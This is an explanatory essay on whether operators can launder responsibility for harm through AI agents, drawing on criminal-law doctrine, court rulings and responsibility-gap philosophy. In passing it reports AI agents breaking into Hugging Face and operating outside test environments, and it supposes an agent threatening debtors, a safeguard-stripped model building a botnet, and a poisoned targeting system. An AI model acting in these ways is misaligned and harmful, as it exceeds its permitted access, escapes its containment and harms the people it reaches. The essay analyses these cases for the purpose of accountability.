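# Can deploying an AI system launder responsibility for harm its operators could not inflict directly?

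## What it would mean to launder responsibility through an AI system

To launder responsibility through an AI system is to have it do something harmful in a way that shifts the blame or the legal consequences away from the person or organisation that deployed it. Long before computers, companies set up subsidiaries to carry their riskier business, and officials referred unpopular decisions to committees. An intermediary (a person, company or system through which someone else's choice produces a result) stands between whoever wanted the outcome and whoever suffered it, so the person who wanted it can say, with varying degrees of truth, that someone else made the choice.

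AI systems can now serve as intermediaries because some of them work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with little human supervision. A carpenter is responsible for what he does with a hammer because the hammer makes no choices, whereas an employee makes choices and has to answer for them. An AI agent chooses how to pursue the goal it is given, but it has no money of its own to pay a fine and no court can send it to prison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes such agents as actors that "lack personhood, accountability and liability" but can still affect the world. People disagree about what happens to responsibility when harm is done through such an agent.

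### The debt-collection example

Suppose a firm in the United States collects overdue debts. The U.S. Code's section *Harassment or abuse* (2023) forbids debt collectors to do anything whose "natural consequence" is to harass, oppress or abuse someone, and its first example is threats of violence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is harassment by a debt collector?* includes harassing texts, emails and social media messages as well as phone calls. A threat may also be a crime. Under another part of the U.S. Code, anyone who sends a threat of injury across state lines with intent to extort money faces up to twenty years in prison. The same provision also covers threats of injury made without intent to extort, according to the Department of Justice's *Overview of Pertinent Provisions*.

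Suppose a debt collection firm uses an AI agent, and the agent sends debtors messages threatening violence unless they pay. A human collector who sent those messages would be committing a crime. The threats are invented for this example, but companies do use AI agents to collect debts. Futurism, citing reporting by Wired, describes how an AI voice agent named Eve pursued a Seattle man over a $266 dispute with a former landlord. The man also said that such bots were calling people about debts they had already settled.

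How much responsibility the firm bears would seem to depend on what it had in mind, so the example needs several versions.

- Case A: the firm orders the agent to threaten debtors.
- Case B: the firm tells the agent only to "raise recoveries", but expects it to use threats.
- Case C: the firm gives the same instruction without expecting threats, and ignores an obvious risk of them.
- Case D: the firm takes proper care over the agent, and nobody could have foreseen the threats.

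The debtor reads the same message in every case. Case A is hardly different from dictating a letter. Case B gives the idea of laundering its appeal, since the instruction looks innocent on paper and the firm still gets what it wanted. The border between C and D can move, because it depends on what people have learned to expect of a technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released a self-copying program, a "worm", onto the internet when such things were new. It multiplied far faster than he had expected. At the time, it was fair to ask whether he was negligent. According to the entry, nobody would find his excuse satisfactory today. An agent's threats might likewise belong to case D in one year and to case C a few years later.

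Arguments about such cases involve four parties. The operator, here the firm, deploys the AI system and sets its goal, access and limits. The developer is whoever trained or built the system, which may be the same firm or a supplier that has never heard of the debtor. A user is anyone who deals with the system directly. The victim, whom philosophers often call the "patient", is the one who suffers the harm. The debtor who reads the threat is a victim and, in a limited sense, also a user.

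In other cases, the operator, user and victim are all different parties. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how MyCity, a chatbot that New York City offered to business owners, told them they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. The city was the operator and the business owners were the users. A waiter who lost tips because of that advice would have been a victim without ever using the system. Nobody at City Hall had written code to produce that answer. In such situations, it is hard to make a clear case against either the institution that deployed the system or the team that built it (Blog of the APA, 2023).

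### Causing, answering and paying

The word "responsible" has several meanings that lawyers and philosophers distinguish. Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate them in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* with a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A captain gets drunk and wrecks a ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the loss of life and property.

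Someone is causally responsible for a result if they contributed to it, whether or not they are to blame. The captain is causally responsible for the wreck, since no explanation of it could leave out the drinking. A young child can also be causally responsible for a disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that there was no reason to expect. The adult plainly caused the explosion, but blame may still be out of place.

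Moral responsibility requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, most accounts share three conditions: the person must have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it; must know of the possible consequences and be able to consider them; and must be free to choose. In every version of the debt-collection example, the firm chose freely, and its causal connection is much the same because no threat would have gone out if it hadn't deployed the agent. The cases differ in what the firm knew. The firm in A knows about the threats because it ordered them, and the firm in B expects them. The firm in C could easily have known of the risk. The firm in D is in the same position as the person at the switch.

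Part of moral responsibility is answerability, which means being the one others can rightly ask to explain and justify what happened. Rubel and colleagues treat answerability as central. They draw on the philosopher Angela Smith, for whom a morally responsible person is open in principle to demands for justification, and on Marina Oshana, for whom it must be appropriate that the person explain their intentions. Other philosophers distinguish more finely between an act reflecting someone's character or values, that person being answerable for it, and that person being a proper target of blame. Much of that debate concerns people whose upbringing has damaged their grasp of right and wrong, which is seldom the situation of a firm that deploys software. But the distinction between answerability and blame matters for operators, because someone can be answerable without being blameworthy. In case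 D, debtors may still fairly demand to know why the firm used the agent and how the firm tested it, though the firm will have a good answer.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, repair it or undergo punishment for it. Someone who did nothing wrong can be liable, as the captain's employer is despite neither drinking nor steering. Criminal liability is usually harder to establish than a duty to pay, because most serious crimes require a particular state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. In case D, a firm might therefore owe its debtors money without being criminally liable. A firm could also be morally to blame for threats that no existing offence covers. Any claim that an AI system relieves its operator of responsibility therefore has to specify which kind of responsibility it means.

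### What the operator could not do directly

Laundering responsibility is only useful if there is some obstacle to doing the harm openly. Saying that the firm "could not" threaten its debtors can refer to four different obstacles, and using an AI agent affects each one differently.

The plainest reason a firm could not inflict the harm directly is that the law forbids it. Its staff could phone someone and threaten them, but the penalty deters the firm. Using an agent gets around this obstacle only if the prohibition does not cover what the agent sends, or if the proof a court would require is not available. The wording of the law may matter a great deal. The harassment provision refers to conduct and its natural consequences, and letting a badly supervised agent contact debtors could itself be conduct of that kind. The extortion offence depends on intent, which gives a firm more to argue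 about in case C than in case A.

Conscience or reputation may instead deter the operator. Rubel and colleagues imagine a university department chair who has full authority to abolish an unpopular subject but wants to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee whose verdict she knows in advance, so that somebody else's name is on it. Remoteness can also weaken conscience by reducing a person's sense of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing makes this point about people who use machines to act on others thousands of miles away, whom they may never know or see. A manager who would be ashamed to threaten a debtor on the telephone may feel little about a line in a monthly report on recoveries. That change in feeling does not imply that the manager is less responsible.

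Sometimes an operator cannot inflict a harm directly because it would need other people's cooperation. A firm that wants to threaten debtors by telephone has to find collectors willing to do it, and any of them may refuse, resign or go to the authorities. If an AI agent will make the calls as instructed, the firm no longer needs these collectors, who are also potential witnesses. An operator that uses an agent to avoid refusals may therefore also leave less evidence against itself, whether or not it planned to.

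Finally, the operator may lack the skill or capacity to inflict the harm directly. According to VICE's *Debt Collectors Want To Use AI Chatbots To Hustle People For Money*, Skit.ai claimed that a digital voice agent could make millions of calls in a few days, at far lower cost than human staff. A small agency could never have harassed that many people by hand. "Laundering" describes this obstacle least well, because a firm that uses an agent to reach more debtors has, on the face of it, only increased its own ability to do harm, without passing the act on to anyone else.

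### Removing, hiding and diluting

The metaphor comes from money laundering. Criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a legal business so that it looks clean, but it remains the proceeds of crime. If responsibility works the same way, an AI system can at most conceal who is responsible. Some writers mean something stronger by laundering responsibility, and others mean something different.

In the strongest sense, laundering responsibility would remove it, so that once the AI system has acted, the operator is no longer responsible for the harm, and perhaps nobody is. In a weaker sense, it would only hide responsibility. The operator would remain as responsible as ever, but others could not see it, prove it or put their questions to the right person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who strips the safeguards from one copy of a future model and has it assemble a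 network of hijacked home computers under the guise of an "optimization" service. The paper argues that nobody can begin to assess that user's negligence before identifying the AI that acted and linking it to the human who sent it. It adds that, other things being equal, the creators of AI systems will prefer that link to be hard to make. The link may be hard to trace even when no one intends it to be. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person who gives one task to an agent, which divides it among thousands of subagents until no human can easily reconstruct what happened.

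Responsibility can also be divided among so many people that each one's share seems too small to justify blame. This is called the "problem of many hands", and the standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, its makers had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and the follow-up on accident reports was poor. AI agents add a new kind of contributor to this problem. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of agents interacting with other agents and people, reports that agents can trigger one another's behaviour until responsibility is diffuse across owners, users and designers.

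Suppose an investigator obtains every instruction, message and log from the debt-collection firm and its suppliers. This complete record would show whether responsibility had been hidden, diluted or removed. If the firm had only hidden its responsibility, the record would reveal it by showing what the firm ordered or expected. If responsibility had been diluted, it would remain diluted even with the full record. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents in detail and still concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry adds that this does not make such cases free of moral responsibility, since many of those involved could have acted differently. If responsibility had been removed, the record would show that harm occurred but that none of the people involved met the conditions for being responsible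 for it.

### The main views

One view is that an AI system is an instrument of whoever uses it, so its acts count as the user's. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts this in terms of delegated human agency and says that accountability "does not migrate". A second view is that some harms from AI systems fall into a responsibility gap, where it seems fitting to hold someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Writers on agency laundering hold that someone usually is responsible and has used the technology to obscure this. Others think the AI system itself should carry duties or liability, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends developing ways for the state and third parties to hold accountable either the AI or an associated entity, such as its owner. The Harvard group that Farrar describes looks to medieval law on dogs, which recognized that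 an animal could have a will of its own but still regulated dangerous dogs through their owners.

These views conflict less often than they seem to, because many of them answer different questions. *Asymmetric Communication* denies that responsibility ever leaves the humans involved, and in the same passage complains that talk of "agentic" AI makes accountability invisible. These claims are consistent, because responsibility can be hidden without being removed. Defenders of a responsibility gap are making a claim about removal, so even a well-documented case of hiding does not refute them. Rubel and colleagues argue at length that operators use automated systems to obscure their responsibility, but leave open whether genuine gaps exist.

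## The view that the AI is an instrument of whoever uses it

On the simplest view, an AI system cannot launder responsibility because it never bears any. A firm that threatens debtors through an AI agent has threatened them, just as if it had sent the threats by post. The agent may plan the campaign and choose the words, but those are details of how the firm acted.

The best argument for this view is that the operator controls the agent. The operator decides whether to use it, what goal to give it, what it can reach and when to stop it, and the debtor has no say in any of this. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025), a study of German law, places control "at the heart of liability". According to *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026), most international lawyers also keep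 responsibility with the human behind the machine. A group of government experts on autonomous weapons has advised that accountability cannot pass to machines. One reason is that a machine cannot feel guilt or suffer from punishment.

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why a business would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI systems were cheaper and also freed it from responsibility for their mistakes. He also objects to companies honouring what their chatbots tell people only when it suits them.

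Schneier's comparisons, though, are with employees, who are not tools. Employers often have to pay for an employee's carelessness, so civil law can hold the operator liable whether an AI agent is more like a tool or more like an employee. Criminal law makes it harder to hold one person liable for another's act. Alldridge (1990) notes in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* that Lord Diplock, in a 1971 case, denied that English criminal law contains the maxim that whoever sins through another sins himself. Prosecutors need some other way to convict one person of a crime that someone else physically carried out, such as the doctrine of innocent agency.

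### Innocent agency

An innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the knowledge or capacity to be guilty of it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman wanted to kill her baby, who was boarding with a nurse. She gave the nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put the laudanum away. Later the nurse's young son gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder.

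The law of the time made this seemingly obvious conviction awkward. English law distinguished the principal, who commits a crime, from the accessory, who helps or encourages it, and nobody could be an accessory unless somebody else was a guilty principal. Here nobody else was guilty, because the mother had deceived the nurse, who never gave the drug, and the boy who gave it was a child who did not know what it was. The mother would therefore go free unless the court treated her as the principal. The doctrine of innocent agency allowed this by treating the boy's act of giving the dose as her own and combining it with her intention to kill.

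She had expected the nurse, not the boy, to give the drug, so the result was the one she intended although it came about by accident. Similarly, operators of AI agents often know what result they want without knowing which steps the agent will take. The legal scholar Glanville Williams, whom Alldridge quotes, drew a general rule from the case. Under this rule, a person who has done the last act he meant to do causes the result, even if someone else's act is the immediate cause, as long as no one else makes a later criminal choice. It is disputed whether an AI system's decision could ever count as such a choice.

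Courts also applied the doctrine outside poisoning cases. In *R v Butt* (1884), a man gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who entered it in the books in good faith, and the court convicted the man as principal of falsifying accounts. If he had given the false information to accounting software instead, there seems to be no reason he would have been less guilty.

### The statutory forms

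American law has put the idea into statutes. Under section 2(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another". The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures, is narrower. Section 2.06(2)(a) makes someone accountable for another person's conduct if, with the state of mind that the offence requires, he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct".

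The difference in wording matters for AI. The federal provision requires an act but does not mention an intermediary. In case A of the debt-collection example, the firm wilfully caused a threat to be sent by ordering it, and sending that threat directly would be a crime. A defence lawyer might object that a computer's output is not an "act", but if the agent did not act, only the firm could have sent the messages. The Model Penal Code formula requires the intermediary to be a "person", and software falls outside the Code's definition of that word, which covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations.

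The Code does settle when an instigator must have a guilty mind. Alldridge illustrates the problem with Fagin, the gang leader in *Oliver Twist*, who sends out children too young to be guilty of a crime to steal handkerchiefs. Criminal law usually requires the guilty mind and the guilty act to coincide, but Fagin might be asleep when a boy picks a pocket. He also doesn't know which handkerchief the boy will take. On Alldridge's reading of the Model Penal Code, the relevant state of mind is the instigator's when he sends the agent out. On that reading, an operator whose AI agent causes harm overnight could not escape liability because everyone in the firm was asleep at the time.

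### Whether the agent is a tool or something more

The doctrine of innocent agency was made for human agents, so it is unclear how it applies to AI. If an AI agent is only a tool, its operator commits the crime directly and the doctrine is unnecessary. But the doctrine may not fit an agent that is more than a tool.

Coco takes the first option. The Statute of the International Criminal Court covers anyone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. Several scholars would apply this provision to AI by treating the system as an innocent agent. Coco disagrees, arguing that an AI system is not a person but "an instrument". He imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy, unaware of the change, deploys the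 system, and it strikes civilians. Coco considers the specialist a direct perpetrator, much as if he had pulled a trigger. He adds that the label matters little, because the human counts as a perpetrator either way.

This view is convincing when the human wanted the crime and arranged for it, but less so when the system chose a harmful method that its operator had not asked for. Criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for American lawyers, argues that generative AI makes it harder to distinguish a tool from an independent actor, because its output can differ from what its makers put in and even from what they intended.

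Suppose the agent is more than a tool. In the early cases, innocent agents were innocent because they were ignorant or very young. The boy in *Michael* did not know he was giving poison. An AI agent that writes a threat may be able to explain, if asked, that such threats are crimes. A human go-between who knew that much would be guilty, and the law would treat whoever gave the order as a leader acting through a guilty subordinate. The AI agent has too much information to resemble the boy, but it has no legal capacity for guilt.

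One solution is to rely on the word "irresponsible" in the Model Penal Code. Someone with a severe mental illness may know that a substance is poison and still not be criminally responsible for giving it. An AI agent could be treated the same way, leaving only the word "person" as an obstacle. According to Alldridge, though, innocent agency traditionally extended to animals. He thinks the case for applying it to animals is in some ways stronger than for people, since the doctrine may have grown out of the rule about using instruments. His example is a man who releases a poisonous snake where it is likely to kill his enemy, a case that can be decided without asking how much the snake understood.

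### Alldridge's criticism

Alldridge would abolish the doctrine. He describes it as "a card to be pulled from the sleeve of the prosecutor" when all else fails, and believes that ordinary rules can serve its legitimate purposes.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of crime. Murder is a result-crime, which means the law forbids causing a death by any means. The mother in *Michael* handed over the laudanum intending to kill, and a child died of it, so a court can convict her of murder without pretending that the boy's act was hers. The same reasoning covers the man with the snake, and it would cover someone who sent an AI-controlled drone to kill a rival. For result-crimes, then, the puzzle about tools and persons largely disappears. A court has to ask whether the defendant's act caused the death, and with what intention, but it doesn't have to decide whether whatever came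 in between was a tool or a person.

Conduct-crimes are harder because the law forbids a particular act. Burglary requires entering a building, and Alldridge asks whether someone who sends in a trained monkey, or a robot, has entered. In *Pratt v. Martin* (1911), the court held that a man who sent his dog onto another's land had not himself entered it. Alldridge thinks this was plainly right, though he concedes that the two leading textbooks on theft disagree. Hacking laws may raise a similar difficulty. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in 2026 that these laws are poorly suited to the acts of autonomous agents. The main federal statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer, so finding the required intent is also a problem when the machine chose the target.

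Some conduct-crimes can be committed only by certain people. In the English case *Cogan and Leak* (1976), a husband, Leak, persuaded a drunken friend to have sex with his wife and led him to believe that she consented, though she did not. At the time, the law presumed that a wife living with her husband consented to sex with him, so Leak could not have been guilty of raping her himself. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting rape and added that he could have been charged as a principal acting through an innocent agent. Alldridge accepts that Leak deserved punishment but rejects the idea that he could have been charged as a principal. Prosecutors would have had to allege that Leak himself had intercourse with his wife against her will, which he had not done and which the law did not then treat as a crime.

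A less disturbing example is *Thornton v. Mitchell* (1940), in which a bus conductor gave careless directions to a driver, who followed them without being careless himself. The court acquitted the conductor of aiding and abetting a driving offence. Alldridge approves, because the principle of legality allows punishment only for conduct that an existing offence covers. Defendants, he writes, "must be convicted *of* something". If careless behaviour by people who aren't driving becomes a serious problem, he adds, Parliament can make it a crime.

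The American scholar Sanford Kadish, whom Alldridge quotes, finds these limits "wholly technical". If a man is guilty when he helps a knowing accomplice commit such a crime, Kadish sees no moral reason to treat him differently when he uses someone who doesn't know what is going on. The Model Penal Code is largely consistent with his view. Under section 2.06(5), someone legally incapable of committing an offence may still be guilty of it through another person, unless that would defeat the purpose of the rule that makes him incapable. The words "or another" in the federal statute also support this view.

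Kadish seems right about blame, since Leak was no less culpable for having used his friend. But Alldridge's objection is harder to answer when the intermediary is a machine, because his own solution is then unavailable. He would convict Leak as an accessory to a wrongful act by someone who had an excuse, which requires a person who did what the law forbids. Criminal prohibitions apply to people and organisations, so an AI agent that drives a vehicle or enters a building does not breach them, and its operator cannot be an accessory. If the operator did not commit the offence either, a court that respects the principle of legality must acquit, and the legislature has to rewrite the offence to cover such cases.

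This gap is real but narrow, and it does not apply to the debt-collection firm. People can send a threat by machine as easily as by hand. The federal rule against harassment applies to debt collectors, and the firm is a debt collector whether or not its software also counts as one.

### Hallevy's three models

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed the best-known scheme for applying these ideas to AI. It consists of three models of liability, which he thought courts could combine.

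- Perpetration via another: the AI system is an innocent agent, and the guilty party is the programmer who designed it to commit the offence or the user who ordered it to.
- Natural and probable consequence: the programmer or user planned no offence, but a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen it as a likely result.
- Direct liability: the AI system itself is guilty, if it meets both the physical and the mental requirements of the offence.

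One of Hallevy's examples of perpetration via another is a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn the factory down at night. Another is a household robot that attacks an intruder on its owner's orders, which he compares to setting a dog on a trespasser. He does not think this model fits an AI system that decides to commit a crime based on its own accumulated experience.

The first model settles case A. The firm is responsible for the threats because it intended them and they were made on its orders. It would still be responsible if the agent had composed every word.

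Case B is less certain, because the firm only told the agent to "raise recoveries". Read strictly, Hallevy's restriction might exclude this case, since the agent itself chose to make threats. But Fagin would be just as guilty if he had only told the boys to bring home something valuable, knowing how they would get it, and the mother in *Michael* was guilty even though she had not planned for the boy to give the dose. The firm's degree of certainty matters more. Coco reports a proposal that courts could infer intent when a user is "practically" or "virtually" certain of the unlawful result. A firm that has watched the agent threaten people every week for a year has that certainty, but a firm that thinks threats are fairly likely, and would be content with them, may not. The model therefore probably covers case B if a prosecutor can prove what the firm expected.

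The instrument model does not settle case C, in which the firm did not expect threats but ignored an obvious risk of them. The extortion offence requires an intent that this firm lacked. Alldridge sees no reason why someone could not recklessly commit a crime through an innocent agent, so the model might cover the firm if a different offence required only recklessness. But recklessness normally means being aware of the risk, and a firm can ignore an obvious risk by never thinking about it. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security describes, the owner of two large, aggressive dogs kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building after repeated warnings and about thirty incidents. The dogs killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted the owner of murder, among other charges. The state's Supreme Court later held that she had the malice needed for murder only if she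 was aware that she was endangering life. Hallevy's second model is aimed at cases like C, but it bases liability on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and whether the AI was an instrument no longer matters much.

Neither of Hallevy's first two models applies to case D, because nobody could have foreseen the threats. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" by the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Kızılırmak considers whether the law should treat some risks of useful autonomous systems as permissible, so that nobody is criminally liable when those risks lead to harm.

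Calling the agent a tool does not change the result in C or D. If the head of a carpenter's hammer flies off and injures someone, people ask whether the head had been loose and whether the carpenter should have noticed. They do not assume he is to blame because the hammer was his. The instrument view rules out the excuse that the machine, not the operator, caused the harm, but it leaves open whether the operator did anything wrong.

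### The view in practice

Courts have mostly encountered the instrument view in civil cases, where nobody has to prove a guilty mind. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after the journey. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected that idea, noting that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay.

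Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, cite the Air Canada case to show what companies risk when they hand tasks to AI agents. They suggest as a starting point that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its user. But Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which puts it closer to case C than to case D. The tribunal did not hold that a company is liable for its chatbot's mistakes even if it has taken reasonable care.

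A German court went further in a ruling of 28 May 2026. Google's search engine shows "AI Overviews", short answers that an AI system writes from search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the overview said the publisher was known for dubious practices and associated it with unrelated companies. Google argued before Munich Regional Court I (2026) that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, and so was liable only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's "own content attributable to it".

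PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. First, the overviews presented the results in their own words and structure. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the article that both overviews cited first did not mention the publishers at all. Third, the victims would have had no adequate remedy if Google were not answerable, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. This third ground is close to a legal argument against laundering, since the court refused to leave a harmful statement with no one responsible for it. Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overviews carried no warning and would be far less useful if everyone had to verify them.

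The court treated the words as Google's own while accepting that nobody at the company believed them. German law protects opinions generously, but the court gave this one less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. Attributing the words to Google was enough for an order to stop repeating the claims, which does not depend on fault in German law, but it would not be enough to establish a crime that requires intent.

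The Munich ruling is preliminary, and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported that Google was set to appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, regards the ruling as part of a convergence, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other.

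These disputes also show that calling an AI an instrument leaves open whose instrument it is. The person who typed the search used Google's system too, yet nobody suggested that the false claims were that person's statement. The Munich court attributed them to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. The debt-collection firm may rent its agent from a supplier and so have no control over the algorithms. The firm would be responsible under Schneier's test, because it deployed the agent, but the supplier might also be responsible under the Munich test.

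Zweifel-Keegan reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticized humanlike language about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said the language was an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Two years earlier, as a commissioner, he had dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the law required proof of substantial injury and that the agency should not punish a developer because other people might use a general-purpose tool to deceive. The FTC later vacated the order against Rytr under his chairmanship.

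The two positions are compatible because both put responsibility on the party that directs the tool. The Rytr dissent argues against moving it to the supplier merely because misuse is possible. In the debt-collection example, Ferguson would presumably pursue the firm and leave its supplier alone unless the supplier had caused some injury itself. But his sentence about tools describes case A, in which someone gives the order. He was speaking after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zweifel-Keegan attributes that incident to poor containment of the agents. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. It reportedly concerns their safety controls, their handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments, so it will depend more on how carefully the companies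 confined the agents than on what anyone told the agents to do.

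## The views that no one is responsible, or that the responsible are hidden

Calling an AI agent an instrument does little to settle who is responsible when nobody ordered or expected the harm. One view is that nobody is responsible, because nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve blame. A rival view is that somebody is responsible, but the technology makes that person hard to identify. The two situations are easy to confuse because in both, the victim asks who is to blame and gets no answer.

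### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way, we blame that person. If the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The difference is whether the product behaved as its operating manual describes, though for a candle the manual is only a common understanding of what candles do. An operator who knows from the manual how a product will behave can control it, and so takes over responsibility for its use.

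Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives on that basis.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
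3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine does when they could not have predicted or controlled it.

Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give these machines up, so it has to face the responsibility gap. In one of his examples, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Neither Sony nor the parents chose to make it gallop. More careful programming would not have solved the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

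Most of the models behind today's AI agents do not retrain themselves while in use, but Matthias's argument doesn't depend on retraining. He also pointed out that nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network what it has learned or failed to learn.

The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak. An operator may be unable to predict a particular act and still know that acts of that kind are likely. Matthias considers such knowledge in a footnote, where he imagines knowing that 97% of elevators run within one percent of their best performance, and dismisses it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But blame does not require a guarantee. A drunk driver can be blamed for hitting someone even if he knew only that driving drunk made a crash more likely. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without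 proper warning of their dangers, but calls this "a different point". It is the main point in the debt-collection case, because the debtors object to the firm letting such an agent contact them at all.

Another of his examples suggests that he does not distinguish blame from answerability. A system for diagnosing lung cancer serves rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its makers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but somebody chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and can explain that choice to the patient.

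### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a harder case, in which the machine does not make a mistake. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It acts with full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and rejects each candidate.

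The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers did not predict. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. But the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it seems to Sparrow to blame the officer for its choices.

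The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave us owing the offender something if the verdict were wrong. He doubts that any machine will ever be able to suffer in this way. If one could, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle in place of a human would still risk a person's life.

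Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. The responsibility gap he describes is therefore a reason not to deploy them, and it does not excuse an operator who does.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow would answer with the example of child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear responsibility for a killing. The example is awkward for him, though, because few people think that no adult is responsible when a child soldier kills. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader who had recruited children and used them in combat.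 The charge concerned his use of the children and not any particular killing, so Sparrow could still argue that no one is responsible for the killings themselves. But the conviction does treat the decision to send children into combat as a crime in its own right.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Hart's drunken captain may have been incapable of steering his ship by the time it struck, but he is still to blame because he could have chosen not to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for an uncontrolled act back to an earlier act that the person did control. Matthias takes his idea of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who defend tracing. Likewise, an operator that cannot control its agent at the moment of harm did control the decision to deploy it. Sparrow's own conclusion supports this reply, because if it is wrong to send the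 weapon into battle, then whoever sends it does something wrong while in full control.

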